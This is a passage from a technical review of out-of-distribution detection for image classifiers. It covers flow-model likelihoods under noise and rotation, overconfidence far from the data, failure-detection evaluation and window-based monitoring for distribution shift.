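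Noise could cause the same reversal, because it makes a picture both less likely and harder to compress. With invented figures in bits per dimension, a clean picture with an NLL of 3.5 and a file size of 5 scores 3.5 − 5 = −1.5. If faint noise raises these to 5 and 7, the score falls to −2 and the noisy picture looks more normal than the clean one. Strong noise is less likely to cause this, because the file size levels off near 8 bits per value while the NLL can keep rising. An NLL of 12 and a file size of 8 would give a score of 4.

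The dataset comparisons do not test this. Viviers and colleagues included a complexity-corrected autoencoder, whose AUROC on CIFAR-10-C rose from 51.0% at the lowest severity to 63.6% at the highest, but these figures average over noise, blur and every other corruption, so a reversal on noise is plausible but unproven.

### What rotation probably does

CIFAR-10-C contains no plain rotation, so neither study shows directly whether a flow assigns rotated photographs a higher or lower likelihood than upright ones. Indirect evidence suggests that the likelihood is often higher. The closest corruption is elastic distortion, which shifts parts of the picture by small amounts, using interpolation. Its AUROC under the NLL was 0.40. Resampling an EEG signal also interpolates, but it lowers the NLL mainly by stretching the signal, so it is a looser comparison.

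Black corners would probably lower the NLL further. At 45 degrees they fill 17.2% of an uncropped picture. If Glow gave them the same NLL as a constant picture (0.59 bits per dimension), the average would fall from 3.46 to about 2.97. The sharp diagonal edges between the corners and the photograph would offset some of this drop.

If this reasoning is right, the AUROC of the NLL should drop below 0.5 at the first step of a rotation schedule. With black corners, it should keep falling as the angle approaches 45 degrees. At 90 degrees, where rotation causes no blur or empty corners, it should return to near 0.5, unless the flow has learned which way up photographs usually are. Spline interpolation should weaken the effect.

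Rotating pictures by 30 degrees and back would be a simple test here too. If this lowers their NLL as much as a single rotation does, the flow is responding to the interpolation and not to the orientation.

### Better models do not always make better detectors

More training can make these failures worse. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood to detect German traffic signs. The AUROC fell from 0.631 after 50 passes through the training data to 0.550 after full training. Bomatter and Gouk likewise found that adding training data made the likelihood worse at detecting resampled EEG signals. A better model of fine detail may give smooth inputs an even higher density.

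Stopping training early does not reliably help, however. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training. The best stopping point also depends on which unfamiliar pictures are to be detected. Montazeran and Köthe used a score based on the gradients of the network's weights. They found that a CIFAR-10 model stopped after 100 passes was better than the fully trained one at detecting faces (0.541 against 0.414) but worse with small ImageNet pictures (0.589 against 0.700).

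Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, report the opposite effect of training. They used a diffusion model to score an input together with a second network's prediction for it, and flagged pairs whose log-likelihood was more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median. In an experiment on predicting waves, longer training made the likelihood a better guide to the prediction error. But most of the inputs flagged there were rougher than the training data, with more fine waves. Likelihood already works for detecting rougher inputs, so the result is little evidence that it works for blurred ones.

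An imperfect model also makes a detector less reliable when the detector takes its expected NLL from the model instead of from real data. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) studied probabilistic circuits, which are networks of simple distributions that allow exact likelihood calculations, in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They set thresholds at the 5% level using samples drawn from the circuit, then tested how well these thresholds detected new classes. On single handwritten digits, reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, typicality detected 62.4% of the new-class inputs and the plain likelihood detected 49.8%. Their false alarm rates on real held-out digits were 8.5% and 7.9%, above the intended 5%.

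Testing batches improved detection but magnified the effect of any misfit between model and data. On tabular data such as census records, the typicality test detected 85.1% of shifted batches of 1,000 but also flagged 75.3% of ordinary ones. The average NLL of a large batch varies so little that even a small error in the expected value becomes significant. If the model's mean is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation, a two-sided 5% test still has a false alarm rate of about 5% on one input, but about 89% on the average of 1,000 inputs. A designer who wants to detect a lasting shift should therefore estimate the mean from a large set of real held-out images.

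## When a high or low score misleads

Suppose a classifier can only tell cars from trucks, and it is given a photograph of a dog. If the dog has some feature that separates trucks from cars, the classifier may give "truck" a probability of 0.99, and the label-free scores will look normal.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the cars and trucks of CIFAR-10 and found that its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on trucks. They argue that this failure is general, because entropy and the largest probability measure label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known class fits the picture. Detection requires a measure of OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the picture came from the training distribution. The two often rise together, so these scores do well in some tests,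 but either kind of uncertainty can be high while the other is low.

### Ambiguous pictures and confident mistakes

An ordinary picture can have high label uncertainty. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs show several objects. If a picture of a desk contains a keyboard and a mug, a good classifier might split its probability evenly between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find pictures that fit several labels. Scores based on uncertainty distinguished these pictures from pictures of new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

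The opposite error, accepting an outside image, occurs when the image contains strong evidence for one class. On photographs of striped textures, all the uncertainty scores that Li and colleagues tested did about as well as guessing. They chose that category to illustrate the problem, so their average over 14 networks and three collections of outside images is better evidence of how common it is. On that average, the largest-probability score had an FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it accepted about two thirds of the outside images.

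Some poor results have a simpler cause, an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark's OOD set included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, which concerns benchmarks without such errors.

Detectors that use a network's internal features instead of its probabilities can fail for a similar reason. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used this distance to detect dogs. The training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the two animals' features overlapped almost entirely and the AUROC was 0.537.

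### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common type of network, rises for inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

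Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α sₖ + aₖ

where sₖ is the slope for class k in that direction and aₖ is a constant. If class m has the steepest slope, its softmax probability is

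1 / (1 + Σ exp[−α(sₘ − sₖ) + aₖ − aₘ])

with the sum taken over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to 0 as α grows, so the probability approaches 1. With slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 and no constants, it is 0.39 at α = 1, 0.84 at α = 10 and 0.997 at α = 30.

The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. These are a negligible share of all directions, provided no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by τ only means the input has to move τ times as far to reach the same confidence.

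Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. No pixel can be brighter than white, so real images can't be scaled without limit and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But when they brought the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received over 95% confidence.

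The theorem matters little for rotation, which keeps pixels within their usual range. It matters more for unclipped noise. The same proof works when we add ever larger multiples of one noise pattern to a photograph, so a label-free score could rise at first and then fall towards zero as the amplitude increases.

Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread probability evenly across classes on noise images, including ones altered to make the network as confident as possible. For a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%. The FPR95 barely changed on CIFAR-100 (71.5% to 71.1%), whose pictures look more like the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the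 original ones far from the data.

### Larger models, Bayesian averages and outside examples

Li and colleagues also tested whether the usual improvements to detectors solve the problem they describe. Larger models helped. On textures, the FPR95 of the largest-probability score fell from 71.0% for ResNet-18 to 48.0% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data.

To estimate how much detectors could improve, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and outside images, although a real detector would not have the outside images for training. Even with DINOv2's features, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. A nonlinear detector might do better, so the shortfall they call irreducible is strictly the limit for linear detectors. Existing detectors still scored well below the linear classifier.

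They object to Bayesian methods because, with unlimited training data, the distribution over weights narrows to a point and the sampled networks stop disagreeing, even though out-of-distribution (OOD) images still exist. Disagreement therefore can't be the same thing as OOD uncertainty. They tested this by applying a simple Bayesian approximation to the last layer of a network that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

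Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles, but they did not test ensembles in this experiment. The MNIST results described earlier only partly support the argument. With ten times as many training digits, the Bayesian network's lead over an ordinary network halved, but the Bayesian network also got better at detection. The extra data probably gave it better features, whereas Li and colleagues kept the features fixed and retrained only the last layer.

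Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on a collection of outside images. It improved the detection of new classes on most of the test sets. However, it also lowered accuracy by over 10% on covariate-shifted images, including those of CIFAR-10-C, which is a large loss if the classifier is supposed to cope with noise.

Adding an "other" class worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar pictures the network saw later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

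The objection also applies to density models, because the best detection score is a ratio of two densities and p(x) is only one of them. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2. The true density of the ordinary inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, ranks inputs from low to high and does better, with an AUROC of 0.92, but nobody could choose it without knowing in which direction the foreign inputs lie.

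### Foreign inputs or wrong answers

Many users would accept a detector that ignored whether an input was out-of-distribution (OOD), as long as it caught the classifier's wrong answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* points out that papers on OOD detection often give failure detection as their purpose but score detectors against an outlier label, which records where the picture came from. Testing failure detection requires a label that records whether the classifier was wrong.

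Li and colleagues tested a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs written about image captions as the OOD data. The FPR95 was about 95% for every score. But these pairs have the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model can still classify them correctly. For a user who cares only about errors, accepting the pairs it classified correctly was the right decision.

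The choice of aim can change the results without changing a single flag. Suppose a detector sees 800 upright pictures and 200 rotated ones:

| Picture and answer | Number | Flagged | Detector's mistakes if the aim is to find rotation | Detector's mistakes if the aim is to find wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, right | 736 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Upright, wrong | 64 | 44 | 44 | 20 |
| Rotated, right | 120 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
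| Rotated, wrong | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 170 | 106 |

The detector flags 55% of the rotated pictures but 79% of the wrong answers. Detecting rotation and detecting errors conflict only in the second and third rows, which cover rotated pictures classified correctly and unrotated pictures classified wrongly. A perfect rotation detector would flag all 200 rotated pictures and no others. Used as an error detector, it would make 184 mistakes, because it would miss 64 wrong answers and flag 120 right ones.

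A classifier's mistakes on ordinary pictures can also make a detector of new classes look worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data and found that many of their errors on ordinary pictures had scores in the same range as OOD pictures. The classifiers made most of these errors with low confidence. Flagging them helps a user who wants to catch errors, but counts as a false alarm when the goal is to discover new classes.

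The reply does not justify the scores when the car-and-truck classifier labels a dog a truck, because the answer is wrong under either aim and the score fails to flag it. The reply does change the verdict on covariate shift. A classifier that handles rotation well gives a rotated boot nearly the same probabilities as an upright one, so its scores contain little sign of the rotation. Li and colleagues similarly argue that designers deliberately build classifiers whose predictions stay the same under such changes, so it makes little sense to use those predictions to detect the changes.

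Label-free scores can also lose information through rounding. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many large softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the detector can't rank those pictures against each other. For an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, the rounding lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 94.9% to 85.9%. The paper recommends 64-bit arithmetic or temperature scaling before the softmax.

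### When the true label arrives later

Although the labelled NLL can't be used to decide whether to accept an answer, it is a valid way to monitor a system when the true outcomes become known later. For example, a weather service finds out the next day whether it rained, and a lender eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid.

NLL can rise because the forecast probabilities are wrong or because the outcomes are harder to predict. If a forecaster correctly gives a 90% chance of rain, the expected NLL is 0.33 nats. In a season when the correct forecast is 50%, it is 0.69, although the forecasts are just as good. Comparing the NLL with the entropy of the forecasts helps to separate the two causes, since the entropy is the expected NLL if the probabilities are right. If it rains on only 70% of the days with a 90% forecast, the mean NLL is 0.76 but the entropy is still 0.33, and the gap of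 0.44 (before rounding) shows that the probabilities are wrong.

An operator who keeps checking also needs to control false alarms over time. Twenty independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) designs tests that control the overall chance of a false alarm under continuous checking. The tests compare a measure such as the error rate with its level on the original data, and they ignore shifts that do little harm. Labels can arrive one at a time or in delayed batches. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has the same aim and also tries to raise correct alarms sooner.

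Because the NLL has no upper limit, a few rare, very large scores could dominate its true mean without appearing in the sample. To use it in such a test, a designer would need to cap the score, perhaps at 5 nats, or assume something about how often extreme values occur.

### Pooling many inputs

A shift too small to detect from one picture can be obvious in the average score of many pictures. Suppose a new camera raises the mean of a label-free score by 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores are normally distributed. The AUROC for single pictures is then only 0.56, and a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate flags 7% of the new camera's pictures.

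Now average the scores of 400 independent pictures. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√400, or 0.05 of the original, so the shift is

z = 0.2 / 0.05 = 4

standard deviations of the average. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would now detect the shift 99% of the time.

The calculation holds only if the pictures' scores are independent. If the scores of every pair of pictures have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.11 and z falls to 1.8. Successive video frames are usually far more correlated than that. A pooled alarm also doesn't identify which pictures to reject, because the same rise of 0.2 in the mean could come from a slight change in every picture or a rise of 2 standard deviations in a tenth of them.

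*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tests pooling on windows of 10 to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its detector sets ten confidence thresholds from held-out data and calculates the minimum share of ordinary photographs that should exceed each one. It raises an alarm when the shares in a new window fall too far below these minimums, so it needs no labels.

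The shifts included rotations of 5 to 25 degrees, Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 1, zooming, and small changes designed to mislead the network. With a ResNet-50, the detector's AUROC over all the shifts was 78% for windows of 10 pictures, 95% for 50 and 100% for 1,000. A simpler test that compared the average entropy with that of held-out pictures reached 64%, 74% and 90%. Bar-Shalom and colleagues pooled all the shifts, so these figures don't show how well the detector handled rotation or noise alone.

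How much each shift harmed accuracy also depended on the network. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 34 percentage points and a small vision transformer's by 75, to under 1%. Rotation by 25 degrees lowered their accuracy by 10 and 14 points, respectively. With large windows, the detector can also pick up shifts that hardly matter. With 1,000 pictures, it detected a slight zoom perfectly, although the zoom lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

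In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) later showed how to turn any single-picture score into a window test. They compared the scores in the window with those of 1,000 reference pictures and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Unlike a comparison of averages, this can detect a change in the spread of the scores. They also combined 14 detectors by converting each detector's score to a p-value. This separated windows of entirely new classes from ordinary ones almost perfectly with only eight pictures per window.

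They also tested whether a score can track accuracy when no labels are available. They fed a network increasingly corrupted ImageNet pictures and averaged the scores over a sliding window of 64. The correlation between the average largest probability and the hidden accuracy was 0.96. This is encouraging for monitoring noise, but because the corruption increased steadily, almost any score that responds to corruption would have a high correlation, and even the lowest in the test was 0.81.

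### Whether success on rotation and noise carries over

The same experiments show how much a detector's rank can depend on the shift. These are some of Dadalto and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Score | New classes, single pictures (AUROC) | Drawings, toys and other renditions, windows of 3 (AUROC) | Corrupted pictures (correlation with accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 83.5% | 83.6% | 0.96 |
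| Distance to similar training pictures | 83.4% | 84.6% | 0.92 |
| Gradient size | 82.6% | 49.7% | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.6% | 71.2% | 0.81 |
| Combination of 14 scores | 89.8% | 94.3% | 0.96 |

The first three scores were almost equally good at detecting new classes, but gradient size was no better than guessing on renditions of familiar classes. The largest probability tied for best on corrupted pictures but did worse than several other detectors on new classes. Testing only on noise would have given a designer no reason to expect these differences.

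*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* found a similar reversal. It measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the largest probability did better than the Mahalanobis distance on corrupted pictures (6.9% against 8.3%) but worse when the test included new classes from CIFAR-10 (23.8% against 21.9%). No method in the study beat the simple softmax scores across the whole range of shifts.

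Which score works best can also depend on the network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified ordinary pictures for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting new classes, the best scores for fine-tuned transformers often measured how poorly a small set of typical feature patterns could reconstruct a picture's features, while other scores worked best for convolutional networks. They also cite a comparison by Krumpl and colleagues of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes, in which no detector was best for every network.

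These reversals make it risky to generalise from rotation and noise to new classes, or even between rotation and noise. The Bayesian networks that did fairly well on rotated digits performed very poorly on noise, and flows detected noise almost perfectly but missed blur.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work on a network without using any OOD data. They measured how tightly each class's training features clustered and how well those clusters lined up with the weights of the last layer. From these measurements they learned rules on one type of convolutional network, then used the rules to shortlist about eight detectors for another type. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. Part of this advantage comes from choosing eight detectors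 instead of one, but random shortlists of the same size did worse. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, though, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.
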